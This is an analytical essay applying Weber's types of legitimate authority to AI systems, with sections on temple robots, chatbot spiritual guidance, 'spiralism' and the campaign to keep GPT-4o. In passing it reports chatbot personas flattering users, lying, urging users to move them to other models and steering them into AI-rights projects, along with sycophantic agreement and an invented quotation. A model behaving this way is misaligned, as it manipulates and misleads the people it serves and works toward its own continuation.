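# Weber's three types of legitimate authority applied to AI systems

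## What Weber meant by authority and its three types

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) developed one of the most influential classifications of authority. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept commands as binding: the sanctity of long tradition, devotion to an exceptional person, and the legality of rules and of the offices they create. The book is A. M. Henderson and Talcott Parsons's English translation of Part One of *Economy and Society*, which was published after Weber's death.

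Weber had human rulers in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, computer programs that can write, advise and decide cases, raise the question of whether people could come to obey a program as they have obeyed kings, prophets and magistrates. Ordinary speech is too imprecise to answer it, because people talk of obeying a navigation app, of a bank's authority over its debtors, and of a scholar who is an authority on Roman coins. Weber's terms distinguish these cases.

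### Power, authority and obedience

Weber defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He found the concept very broad, since almost any personal quality or circumstance, such as having a weapon, a fortune or a secret, can let someone impose their will. He wanted a more precise concept for studying rule.

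Weber defined authority (*Herrschaft*) as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. The German word has no exact English counterpart. Parsons used "imperative control" or "imperative co-ordination" for the general idea, and "authority" where the people who obey regard the command as legitimate, as they do in most of the cases in Weber's text. Other translators write "domination". Weber's general idea was broad enough to include a Bedouin chief who levies contributions on passing caravans, although the travellers belong to no group he leads and only happen to have come within his reach. The three types cover only legitimate authority.

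In Weber's sense, a person obeys when they make the content of a command the basis of their action for its own sake, solely because of the formal obligation and regardless of what they think of the content. A clerk who rejects an application for arriving an hour late obeys, even if he thinks the deadline is silly. He obeys whether he submits grudgingly or agrees with the deadline. A driver who turns left on an app's recommendation because he thinks that way is quicker is not obeying, since he would ignore the app if he knew a better road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber cites a further passage, according to which outward compliance is not enough for *Herrschaft* because people must also accept the command as a valid norm.

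Authority in this sense can begin in a free contract. A worker agrees to take a job and then follows the employer's instructions about how to do it. An official may resign at any time but carries out orders until then. The worker's claim to wages gives the worker no authority over the employer, even though a court will enforce it. Weber treated that claim as a contractual right to receive something, which differs from a right to give orders.

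### Why influence does not count

Weber did not use the word "authority" for a monopoly's ability to dictate terms to its customers, or for influence that comes from erotic attractiveness or from skill in sport or discussion. His main example is a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel. The bank has only power over the others at this point. It would acquire authority if its management gave them orders, claimed that they must obey, could expect them to obey whatever the orders contained, and supervised the results.

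Skill in discussion is the item on that list most relevant to AI. Suppose a program argues so well that most people who consult it change their minds and act accordingly. They act because its reasons convinced them, and would have acted differently otherwise. Obedience, by contrast, does not depend on the real or apparent merit of what is commanded. The program's skill in argument would therefore give it influence, possibly far more than most officials ever have, but not authority.

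Weber admitted that the boundary is blurred. He saw many intermediate steps between simple indebtedness and debt slavery, and he thought that even a fashionable salon could come very close to ruling its guests. Advice can also move toward authority. Someone who has stopped weighing a program's recommendations, and follows them whatever they contain, already meets one of the conditions that Weber set for the bank, but there is still no claim that people owe compliance. If users came to feel that ignoring the program was a breach of duty, and not just a risk, their relation to it would start to look like authority.

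### Legitimacy and the ruler's staff

Legitimacy in Weber's sense is the belief, held by the people who obey, that the commands bind them. People also comply out of habit, calculation, affection for the ruler or attachment to an ideal, and usually from several of these motives at once. Weber needed the concept of legitimacy because he thought that even together these motives are normally too unreliable to sustain a system of rule for long without that belief.

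Weber's reasoning rests on a ranking of social orders by their stability. An order people follow purely for advantage is the least stable, because they can drop it when the advantage ends. An order they follow from habit lasts longer, because anyone who departs from a custom faces small annoyances as long as most others follow it. An order they consider binding is the most stable. Weber illustrated the difference with three routines. Furniture movers advertise when many leases expire, because it is profitable. A salesman calls on certain customers on fixed days, from habit or interest. A civil servant arrives at his office at the same hour every morning partly from habit and for his salary, but also because the department's rules oblige him to, and breaking them would usually offend his sense of duty.

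Weber inferred this from experience and did not measure it. He also complicated the claim by observing that the self-interest of dealers in a market often produces far more stable conduct than duties and norms would. The two remarks are compatible because dealers already have an interest in acting as they do, so nobody has to command them. A ruler regularly wants subjects to do things they have no interest in doing at the time, and a sense of obligation then helps secure their obedience.

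People can comply with authority without believing it is legitimate. Weber noted that individuals and whole groups may feign loyalty out of self-interest or submit because they are helpless, and that rulers sure enough of their guards can even drop the claim to legitimacy. For classification, it is enough that people treat the claim as valid to a significant degree. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree. A thief's secrecy shows that the criminal law is valid in his society, while a law that nearly everyone evades has little or no validity.

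Authority that is legitimate in Weber's sense is not necessarily morally right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates Weber's descriptive concept, which concerns what people believe, from normative concepts, which concern whether power or authority is justified. The philosopher Joseph Raz supplies a well-known normative test: an authority is justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Applied to a program, Raz's test would depend on how well people fared by following it. Legitimacy in Weber's sense would depend on whether people think they must follow the program, regardless of how good its directives are. Even poor directives would have it if a whole town treated them as binding.

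Critics have found this neutrality troubling because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their common charge, anything goes on Weber's view so long as the ruler fits the political morality of the ruled. The neutrality is useful, though, for asking whom or what people would in fact obey. The political theorist David Beetham made a sharper objection, reported in the encyclopedia's article on political legitimacy. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their merely believing in it is not sufficient. People's views about what entitles anyone to rule can conflict with their views about a particular ruler. For example, a man who pays a forged tax demand believes he owes the money, although he does not owe it by his own standards of who may levy taxes. Weber's concept accounts for the man's belief, but showing that the belief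 is mistaken by his own standards requires a concept like Beetham's.

The subjects' belief is seldom enough, because ruling a considerable number of people normally takes an administrative staff, a dependable group that carries out the ruler's policy and commands. Parsons (1947), in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, described the resulting structure as a chief at the top, a staff that obeys the chief and commands others, and the ordinary members of the group. The head of a household can manage without a staff, but Weber held that in larger groups the habit of obedience decays unless somebody continually applies and enforces the order.

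The ruler is therefore stronger than any single member of his staff but weaker than all of them together, and anyone who wants to replace him must either build a rival staff or win over the existing one. Weber drew on the German revolution that followed the First World War, which was under way as he wrote. Defeat had ruined the old government's prestige, but its officials kept working, and the new rulers took over the administration nearly intact. Weber thought the officials stayed partly to protect their salaries and pensions, and partly in response to an appeal to their sense of duty, since a breakdown of the administration would have left the whole population, including them, without basic necessities.

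An AI that gave commands in such a structure would need a staff willing to carry them out. An AI could also do work that a staff now does, and the ruler would then no longer need the loyalty of the people the AI replaced.

### The three grounds side by side

Weber sorted systems of authority by the kind of legitimacy they claim, because he thought this claim shapes the kind of obedience, the kind of staff and the way rulers exercise power. The table sets out the pure form of each type.

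| Type of authority | Whom or what people obey | Why they think it binding | Who carries out the commands | Where obedience stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The person who occupies a position handed down from the past | The order, and the status of those who command under it, have always existed | Kin, dependants, favourites and vassals, tied to the chief by personal loyalty | At the limits that tradition sets; inside them the chief has a sphere of free discretion |
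| Charismatic | The leader personally | The leader has exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character | Disciples or followers whom the leader calls for their own charismatic qualities, without offices or salaries | Where the followers' belief in the leader's gift stops |
| Rational-legal | The impersonal legal order, and a person only as the holder of an office | The rules are legal, and those appointed under them have a right to command | Trained officials in a hierarchy, typically on fixed salaries | At the edge of the office's sphere of competence |

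An order to hand over grain would work differently under each type of authority. Villagers under a traditional lord give him his customary share because their parents gave it to his father. If he demands double, they may resist him for overstepping the old limits, without questioning lordship itself. The followers of a prophet may hand over the entire harvest because he asks for it. They may stop obeying if his promises fail for long, especially if following him brings them no benefit. A taxpayer in a modern state pays the statutory rate to whoever holds the collector's post. She owes that person nothing more, either as collector or as a private individual, and she can take a grievance to a higher office.

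Under traditional and charismatic authority people obey a person, while under legal authority they obey a set of rules, and obey a person only because those rules require it. This is why a taxpayer's duty stays the same when the tax collector changes. An AI that sought obedience would need people to believe that it holds an inherited position (traditional), that it has an extraordinary gift (charismatic), or that valid rules have given it a job (legal). How demanding the third belief is depends on Weber's full list of what makes an official, which is much longer than the last column of the table suggests.

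Weber's three types do not cover every basis of legitimacy he recognized. In an earlier chapter on social orders in general, he named another, the rational belief that an order expresses an absolute value, and used natural law as his standard example. He did not match this basis with a type of ruler. Democracy also fits the scheme badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber treats it at one point as a fourth type of legitimacy, at others as no legitimate *Herrschaft* at all because it aims to abolish the distance between ruler and ruled, and elsewhere as a rare offshoot of charisma. These problems matter less for a single parking warden or program than for the constitution of a whole state, but they are a reason not to treat the three types as a complete list.

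### Ideal types and a real mixture

Each of Weber's three types of authority is an ideal type, a pure concept that scholars use to analyse impure cases. "Ideal" here means "existing as an idea" and does not imply approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1904 definition, which says that an ideal type is formed by the "one-sided accentuation of one or more points ..." and cannot be found anywhere in reality. He modelled the method on economics. To understand a stock exchange panic, Weber suggested working out what the dealers would have done if they had been perfectly rational, then using the departures from that course to see what fear contributed.

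Weber returned several times to Napoleon's rule, which mixed types of authority. Its root was charismatic, because Napoleon had risen to the throne through exceptional gifts. He seized power by force and afterwards held a plebiscite, a popular vote to confirm his position, which added a formal basis in the consent of the governed. The same movement produced a strict bureaucracy and a new legal code. A Frenchman who obeyed one of the emperor's officials may therefore have been respecting the law, revering Napoleon, or both. With the ideal types, an observer can accept both descriptions and identify which part of the arrangement rested on which belief, and so what would probably collapse if the emperor lost his battles.

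Legal authority is never purely legal. Weber pointed out that belief in legality becomes a habit, which makes it partly traditional, and that a long run of conspicuous failure can ruin any government, however lawful. An AI that gained a position of command would almost certainly draw on a mixture too. People might accept its rulings partly because a statute provided for them, partly because they were used to them, and partly out of awe at what the machine could do.

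### Holding, faking and going around authority

Weber's account of authority may not apply to machines at all. He limited "action" to human behaviour to which the acting individual attaches a meaning, and he mentioned machines only as things that people make and use, which can be understood through their relation to human purposes. He also described *Herrschaft* as one person successfully giving orders to others. A strict reader could conclude that an AI, like any other tool, cannot hold authority.

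But for Weber, legitimacy depends on what the people who obey believe. Even charisma, the most personal of the three types, depends on how followers regard the leader, not on how the leader would rank by any outside standard. If this is the test, one can apply it to a program without first deciding whether the program has intentions. Doing so goes beyond anything Weber wrote but keeps to his method, and it lets us define three situations.

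An AI *holds* authority when people treat its own commands as binding because they believe that it, or whoever fills its position, is entitled to give them. It *fakes* authority when it gets people to obey through a false belief about who gave a command or what entitled them to give it. It *goes around* authority when it gets a result without anyone believing it is entitled to command, for instance when a human office-holder adopts its output.

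Consider a driver who returns to her car and finds a parking fine of 60 euros.

Suppose first that the city has passed a by-law that lets an AI system decide parking cases and issue fines in its own right. The driver knows this and thinks her fine is harsh, but she pays it because the system issued it under rules she accepts. The AI then holds rational-legal authority over a very small range of matters. It holds this authority even though her respect is really for the by-law, just as a human warden would. However, she may regard the system as a device, like a parking meter, that the traffic department uses to apply its own decisions. In that case the department has issued the command and the AI is equipment. The AI holds the authority only if people take the decision to be its own, made in a position that the rules have given it.

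Now suppose that the notice is a forgery. Someone has used an AI to copy the city's letterhead and wording, or an AI agent has produced the notice unprompted, and the payment goes to a private account. As before, the driver pays because she believes that the city's rules oblige her to. Her obedience is real, and so is the city's authority, which the forger is using, but she is wrong about where the command came from. A sender can also fake only the entitlement to command, as when a real city employee issues fines that he has no power to issue.

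Weber hesitated over whether to count Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a charismatic leader, because Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. Yet in the same passage he insisted that sociology must treat all such figures on a level with the greatest heroes and prophets. If authority is defined purely by belief, it is hard to distinguish a successful impostor from a genuine leader. This is why faked authority is defined here as authority that rests on a false belief about its source or the holder's entitlement to it, rather than as authority that produces weaker obedience.

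In the last version, an AI scans photographs of the street and suggests a fine to a parking officer, who looks at the suggestion and signs. The driver obeys the officer, and the officer treats the suggestion as information she may use or discard. Nobody has a false belief or thinks the AI has the right to fine anyone, but the driver still pays the amount it proposed. The AI has influenced the outcome without exercising authority. The same is true of an AI that persuades the driver to park elsewhere or pays her to do so.

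One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the driver would react if she learned exactly how the notice came about. Under the by-law, she would still think the AI's fine obliged her to pay. If the notice was forged, she would tear it up. If an officer had signed the fine, she might grumble about the software, but she would still regard the officer's signature as what makes the fine binding.

An officer who approves every suggestion unread, because she is busy and the software is usually right, still has the authority, and the AI has none even if its suggestions fully determine the outcome. The AI would hold authority over her if she came to believe that she was obliged to sign whatever it proposed, and signed even when she thought the proposal was wrong. The driver, who knows nothing of this, would still be obeying the officer.

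## Traditional authority: obedience to what has always existed

Traditional authority is sustained by the belief that the order has always existed, but that belief need not be true. A chieftaincy that a colonial officer invented eighty years ago could count as traditional if the villagers now think it has always existed.

People know that every AI system is recent, so an AI seems badly placed to hold traditional authority. But some forms of this authority depend more on knowledge of precedent than on an ancient bloodline.

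### The chief and his two spheres

Weber called the traditional ruler a personal chief, to distinguish him from an official's superior. The chief's staff are retainers, and the people he rules are his comrades or subjects, whereas a legal order has members. Loyalty to him holds the group together, and in the simplest case people acquire it through a common upbringing.

Tradition fixes some of the chief's commands and leaves others to his discretion. That discretion can be very wide, because duties of personal loyalty have no definite limit. He can grant or refuse favours as he pleases, often in return for gifts. If he follows any principles in doing so, they are ideas of fairness or practical good sense, not formal rules. Parsons pointed out that a chief, unlike an official, may demand services that nobody has specified, provided he breaks no tradition and does not encroach on those above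 him.

In the pure type of traditional authority, nobody can openly make new law. A ruler who needs a new rule claims that it was always in force and that he has only now recognized it through his wisdom. For example, an elder who wants to stop goats from stripping a hillside would announce that the ancestors always rested the slope in dry years and that people had grown careless, whereas a modern council would pass a new by-law. The only documents that count in a dispute about such a rule are records of precedent. Weber noted that medieval courts which judged by precedent were often the main source of a locality's law, so whoever states the precedents can greatly influence the law.

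### Elders and patrimonial rulers

The forms of traditional authority differ mainly in whether the ruler has a personal staff. In a gerontocracy, the elders, originally the oldest members by age, rule because they know the group's sacred traditions best. In patriarchalism, one person rules a household under a fixed rule of inheritance. Neither elders nor patriarchs have a personal staff, so they depend on the members' willingness to comply. The members regard the position as existing for the benefit of the whole group. Parsons thought such a ruler was more of a "sage" than an "executive". Tradition binds this ruler more tightly than any other kind of chief.

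A chief who acquires a personal staff, and above all soldiers, tends to become what Weber called a patrimonial ruler. He treats authority as a possession that he can sell, pledge or divide among his heirs. With slaves or mercenaries to enforce his will, he can exercise discretion beyond the traditional limits. The staff can also become the real rulers. The Mamelukes were formally purchased slaves, yet Weber judged that they monopolized government as completely as any feudal class ever did.

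### What an AI lacks and what it could supply

An AI has no ancestors, inherited rank or old age, and it did not grow up with the people it would command. A simulation of a dead leader only borrows these things from the person it imitates. The Albanian government presents its AI minister in traditional costume, which is an even weaker substitute.

Weber's definition requires that a traditional ruler be chosen by inherited rules, but those rules can use criteria other than birth, so descent matters less than it first appears. Traditions older than computers contain no rule for selecting a machine. Anyone who wanted to install one as chief would be innovating, and would have to present the innovation as something old.

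An AI could more easily gain traditional authority as a member of the chief's staff. Weber observed that slaves and freedmen often rose to the highest posts in patrimonial administrations, and that even some Grand Viziers had once been slaves. Royal households also commonly kept a physician and an astrologer. A chief could give an AI a place among such retainers, and his subjects might obey its orders because he had favoured it. Its authority would last only as long as his favour. Weber added that tasks a chief assigns on the spur of the moment tend to become permanent, so the AI's temporary role could eventually become a customary post.

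The role of the elder who interprets tradition suits a language model best. A system trained on a community's chronicles, judgments and commentaries could recall more precedents than any living person. It could also find an old passage to support a new rule, so that the rule could be presented as a rediscovered one. Whether it would then hold authority depends on how the villagers use the passage. If they read it and decide for themselves what it requires, the AI has only helped them find it, and they are obeying the tradition. If an elder adopts the passage and pronounces the rule, the AI has influenced the rule but the elder holds the authority. The AI holds authority only if the villagers treat its reading as settling the matter, even when they would have read the text differently. If it invented the passage, they are obeying a fabricated text.

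Wide access to old cases could also weaken the authority that comes from knowing them. Weber pointed out that when few people could read and write, rulers came to depend on those who could, most strikingly in China. An elder's word carries weight partly because few others know the old cases. If every household can use an AI to search the same archive, and both parties to a quarrel can find a precedent that supports them, the elder loses his advantage, but the AI does not necessarily gain it.

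### Robots in temples and churches

The best-known machine in a traditional religious role is Mindar, an android that began preaching to the public in March 2019 at Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto. Baffelli explains in *The Android and the Fax* that the temple developed it with the roboticist Ishiguro Hiroshi and presents it as a manifestation of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. This is close to Weber's fiction of recovery. The temple could give a new machine an old identity because Buddhist scripture already describes Kannon as taking whatever form suits the listener.

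The monks also welcomed Mindar with a traditional opening ceremony of chanting, bowing, drums and bells (The Diplomat, 2019), although not everyone in the temple's senior ranks approved of the technology. Baffelli reports that some visitors cry during the sermon, while others think it inappropriate for a robot to preach in a temple. Good Morning America's *Robot 'deity' preaches Buddha's scripture in Japanese temple* features a 62-year-old worshipper who comes every week.

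None of this is obedience to a machine, because Mindar makes no decisions and gives no orders. It delivers a fixed 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, a widely known Buddhist text. The tears show that the performance can move people, as a film or a recording of a dead teacher can.

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) mentions two Christian counterparts. In 2017, a Lutheran church in Wittenberg installed Bless-U-2, which reads blessings in five languages. SanTO reached South American Catholics in 2019 with a promise that it would listen to confessions and offer personal encouragement from the Bible. Unlike a penance imposed by a priest, a blessing or word of encouragement doesn't command the listener to do anything.

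Jackson and colleagues also ran three studies of how people respond to automated preachers. The table gives their main results. In it, β is a standardized regression coefficient, where zero means no effect and a negative value means a lower score for the machine.

| Setting | Design | People analysed | Perceived credibility | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodaiji, Kyoto | Survey of visitors leaving either Mindar's building or the human preacher's; no random assignment | 398 | 3.12 for the robot and 3.51 for the human on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations | 68% gave some of their 1,000-yen payment to the temple after the robot's sermon, against 80% after a human's |
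| Taoist temple, Singapore | Random assignment of days to a robot or a human preacher, with the same sermon | 239 | Robot 1.15 points below the human (β = −0.57); the temple itself 0.80 points lower on robot days (β = −0.41) | Smaller donations, less willingness to hand out flyers, and slightly less willingness to pass on the message |
| Online, United States | One sermon, which the researchers attributed to an AI or to a human preacher | 274 Christians | 4.40 for the AI and 7.55 for the human on a ten-point scale (β = −0.54) | 5.41 for the AI and 6.41 for the human on a ten-point scale (β = −0.19) |

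The Kyoto result is the closest to ordinary temple life but the hardest to interpret. The two preachers gave different sermons, and only 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in God, against 62% of those who saw a human. The odds of donating were about half as high after the robot's sermon (an odds ratio of 0.52), and controlling for earlier donations and religious beliefs raised the odds ratio only slightly, to 0.56. The gap was concentrated among visitors who thought highly of human preachers and was almost absent among those who rated them low.

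Using an identical sermon in Singapore removes one of these problems. Donation scores were roughly a quarter lower on robot days. The size of the effect on flyers is less certain, because the paper reports an odds ratio of 0.73 but its regression coefficient implies about 0.52. The researchers also randomized days, not individual visitors, over only two weeks. They analysed visitors as independent cases, so a few unusual days could have affected the result more than the statistics suggest.

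The online participants only imagined how they would feel if they heard the sermon at their own place of worship. They attributed much less capacity to think and feel to the AI (3.28 against 8.57), and in the researchers' statistical model this accounted for its lower credibility. Jackson and colleagues had expected this. Their theory holds that people learn from those who prove their sincerity by giving something up, as a celibate priest does, and a robot has no beliefs to be sincere about and feels no loss.

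But that theory concerns a preacher's personal example, which is closer to Weber's charismatic type than to his traditional one. The survey asked whether the preacher was a good role model and believed the message. A hereditary priest could fail on both counts and the villagers could still obey him because of his position. The studies therefore show that a robot makes a poor role model, but not that it could never fill a traditional post. The fall in the Singapore temple's own credibility is more relevant to tradition, because it suggests that an old institution may lose standing when it replaces a priest with a robot.

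The studies did not test whether anyone would treat a robot's word as binding. Jackson and colleagues suggested that some worshippers may see the robot as an instrument of the temple, like a laptop playing a sermon. The online participants were less sure that the AI was only a tool. When asked whether the program or its human trainer was more responsible for the sermon, they answered near the middle of the scale. On this evidence, people treat religious machines as a means of conveying a teaching they already know, more like a reference book than a chief.

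Religious law would provide a clearer test. A fatwa is a Muslim jurist's answer to a question such as whether taking medicine breaks a fast. It is ordinarily a nonbinding opinion, and the questioner may consult someone else. Suppose a believer puts the question to a chatbot and dislikes the answer. If she checks it with a scholar before acting, she is using the chatbot as a reference. The chatbot has authority over her if she follows the answer because she thinks it would be wrong to ignore it.

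### Three generations of water

No AI has yet been in use for several generations, so the question needs a thought experiment. Suppose an AI has allocated a village's irrigation water for three generations, and nobody alive remembers the committee it replaced. Each Sunday it announces which farm may open its gate and for how long, and the farmers open the gates themselves.

Long habit alone does not give this AI traditional authority. In the chapter *The Fundamental Concepts of Sociology*, Weber described much habitual behaviour as an almost automatic reaction to a familiar stimulus. He called a regular pattern of behaviour a "custom" when it rests on long familiarity. People follow a custom without thinking or because it is comfortable, and nobody requires them to. He gave the example of breakfast, which most people eat in much the same form every morning although nothing obliges them to.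 Farmers who open their gates for the same reasons are following a custom, however many generations have done it before them.

A dry year would help to show what the villagers believe. The AI might cut one family's turn from six hours to three, when the family could easily leave the gate open overnight. If they close it on time because they think taking extra water would be wrong, since the village has always taken its water as the AI gives it, they are treating the allocation as legitimate on traditional grounds. Custom and self-interest would explain their compliance if they closed it only because their neighbours plan around the timetable and would make trouble.

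Even so, the villagers may revere the timetable rather than the AI. Replacing the AI with a clerk who reads out the same hours would test this. If nobody minds, the villagers were only following the timetable. If they protest that the clerk has no right to divide the water, they have come to attach that right to the AI's position. Their response to an unprecedented cut in water would also be evidence, since a traditional chief can decide matters that tradition leaves open.

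Such a belief becomes easier to form as time passes. Weber thought that custom gradually turns into rules that people enforce, and that inherited practice has everywhere been an important source of those rules. By the third generation, nobody is left who remembers when the arrangement was new, but records may still show that it once was. A water system has an installation date, a supplier and an update history, and a farmer who learns that an engineer changed the formula last spring may conclude that he has been obeying the engineer.

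## Charismatic authority: devotion to an exceptional person

Being new weakens an AI's claim to traditional authority but not to charismatic authority. Weber described charisma as a force that repudiates the past, so a charismatic leader does not need predecessors. Some chatbot users already talk like religious converts, saying that a program has awakened, revealed hidden truths to them or saved their lives. They may not obey it, however, because people can be devoted to someone without taking orders from them.

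### The prophet and his disciples

Weber took the word "charisma", which means "gift of grace", from early Christian vocabulary. He used it for a personal quality that sets someone apart, so that others treat them as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. His examples include prophets, healers, war heroes and berserkers, who fought in a frenzy.

Charisma is valid only if followers recognize it, but they do not think that their recognition creates it. They recognize the leader freely, in response to a sign or proof, which was originally always a miracle. Once they believe in his mission, they consider it their duty to recognize him and act accordingly. Weber remarked that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on the attitude of the masses. War leaders treated people who ignored them as failing in their duty, even when joining the expedition was formally voluntary.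 A disciple who ignores the prophet's call therefore believes he has done wrong, unlike a fan who skips a concert.

A charismatic leader has to keep proving himself, because his followers may desert him if his promises keep failing. Even a Chinese emperor, who inherited his charisma, had to do public penance after a drought, flood or lost war, and such a disaster could force him to abdicate.

The disciples whom a leader calls have no career, since nobody appoints, promotes or dismisses them. They typically share what they have and live on gifts rather than salaries. The leader judges each dispute afresh, without applying rules or precedents, and imposes new obligations. Weber summed up this attitude with a biblical phrase, "It is written …, but I say unto you …" If a rival claims the same authority, only one can be right, and they settle the matter by a contest of magic or by fighting.

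Pure charisma is also opposed to routine. Charismatic leaders despised regular income from steady economic activity, though they were not always poor, since warriors seized booty and some leaders received enormous gifts.

### A program in the leader's place

Weber wrote of an individual personality, and a language model does not easily fit that description, because a company runs many copies of it at once and it can take on a different character, or persona, in each conversation. But only the followers' view counts, so it is enough that they regard something as an individual, and some users do. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes someone whose companion, Rui, ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user called the same model Hugh. The apostles all followed one man, whereas a million users may be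 attached to a million characters that give them different advice. Each character might have authority, but only over its own user.

Feats of competence count as proof of charisma only if people take them as signs of a gift. A farmer who trusts a weather program because its forecasts have been right is relying on its record, and would readily switch to a better program. The forecasts would count as proof of charisma if they convinced him that the program was entitled to tell him whom to marry. Competence also soon stops looking miraculous. The exceptional powers Weber describes are out of reach of ordinary people, but anyone can open the same app, and each new release makes the last one's achievements look ordinary.

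Errors should undermine the proof of a chatbot's charisma, but that depends on what the user accepts as proof. *From churches to chatbots* (Richter, 2026) describes a Houston rabbi, Josh Fixler, who presented an AI-generated sermon to his congregation in 2023. The chatbot had apparently invented a quotation from the medieval scholar Maimonides, and Fixler has not repeated the experiment. He was judging the chatbot as a writing tool, whereas someone who feels calmer after every conversation may regard that relief as the proof, and a false quotation would not weaken it.

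An AI differs most from a prophet in how little it demands of people. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) reports researchers' observation that AI often agrees with its users instead of posing the hard questions that spiritual growth requires. A leader who only approves of what his followers already want gives them nothing to obey. Agreement also makes obedience hard to detect. If a woman who wants to leave her job resigns after her chatbot encourages her, she may have obeyed it or simply welcomed its approval.

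Private conversations with a chatbot also don't create a community by themselves. Weber thought that a charismatic group rests on an emotional, communal bond, and men who stayed home from a war leader's expedition faced disdain. Someone who ignores a chatbot's advice in private loses nobody's respect. If a program gave all its users the same instruction, many might comply, but each would have to sustain the sense of duty alone. Users would have to find one another before they could enforce that duty as a group.

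### Chatbots as spiritual guides

Most people who ask a chatbot for guidance seem to want comfort. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the religion scholar Shipley (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley asks whether this could be the start of a new kind of religious movement. The figures do not show whether it is, because they do not distinguish people who consider the advice from people who feel bound by it.

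Bharath describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old daughter died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the mother that the death was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Her sister thought the answer cruel, and the family rejected the guru and turned to ChatGPT, which was available at any time, did not judge them and, unlike the guru, made no demands of them.

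An American, Siraj Raval, told Richter that an app simulating conversations with Jesus had made him feel "listened to by a presence that was divine". He asked it how to forgive and how to act morally. If he had treated its answers as commands, he would have been obeying what he took to be the word of Jesus, and the app's authority would have derived from Jesus's. Other apps draw on the authority of living teachers. The Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and the self-help author Deepak Chopra offers a "Digital Deepak". In some traditions, however, a teacher also has to pass on something besides information. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda objects in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) that AI "can't actually transmit spirituality".

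Other users became devoted to the AI itself. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) recalls the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who claimed in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was conscious and felt compassion for humanity. Yet Lemoine said he had been teaching LaMDA to meditate, which made him its teacher rather than its disciple. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a teacher who told Rolling Stone that her partner first used ChatGPT to organize his schedule and within weeks was weeping over messages that called him a "spiral starchild". "He would listen to the bot over me," she said. Her remark suggests that he gave unusual weight to what the program said, but not that he felt obliged to obey it.

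The closest thing to a following is "spiralism", a loose set of beliefs about AI consciousness, with the spiral as its main symbol. According to the news site Sify, followers say that chatbots revealed the ideology to them. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a recurring sequence that became common in April 2025. A user, typically of GPT-4o, announced that a persona had awakened. The user and the persona then began a project, such as a manifesto, a website or a campaign for AI rights. Some users eventually posted almost nothing but the persona's text. Lopez judged that most of these users had not previously been inclined to start such projects.

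Several details fit Weber's account. The users tried to win converts and worked without pay or office, although the personas often gave them the title "Flamebearer". They commonly moved a persona to another company's model, often at the AI's suggestion. Lopez found that users most often broke free when the AI told too blatant a lie, much as a prophet loses his followers when his proofs fail. Other details fit badly. The personas mostly cooperated with one another's plans despite having different doctrines, whereas prophets with rival claims fight. Some personas opposed spiralism, but they seemed only to mirror their users' views.

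One commenter on Lopez's post suggested that the users were misguided altruists who posted the AI's messages because they believed a sentient being was in trouble. On this interpretation they were helping the AI rather than obeying it, just as an aid worker can bring water to a thirsty man without thinking he has a right to command her. Lopez replied that many users also felt hopeful, and special for being early witnesses to a new era, and Lopez thought the AI had encouraged this self-importance. These feelings are closer to a disciple's sense of being called. Lopez read what people posted but did not ask them whether they would have felt guilty about refusing, so the survey is not enough to decide between the two interpretations. It also does not include a count of the accounts that followed the pattern.

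Sometimes the charisma may belong to a human intermediary. KQED, a public broadcaster, describes self-proclaimed prophets who claim spiritual awakenings through chatbots. If people follow such a prophet, they obey him as their leader, and the chatbot serves as his oracle. One hostile commentator knew of no settled organization a year after the first wave of posts. The Honest Broker's *The Ten Commandments of the New AI Religion* predicted an AI church with clergy, rituals and tithing, but conceded that it did not yet exist.

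### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The protest against GPT-4o's withdrawal left much more evidence. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision. Users organized throughout this period under the hashtag #keep4o.

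Many users were plainly attached to GPT-4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 X accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person wrote of being "in full grief mode". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who had cried all morning and pleaded, in the paper's translation, "Please let us choose the earlier model again."

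The protesters directed their demands at OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows the most common reasons and demands. The percentages overlap because a post could contain more than one reason or demand.

| Reasons for keeping GPT-4o (22,879 posts that gave one) | Share | Demands (27,560 posts that made one) | Share |
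|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | Restore or keep access | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Stop altering the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | Give users more control over models | 20% |

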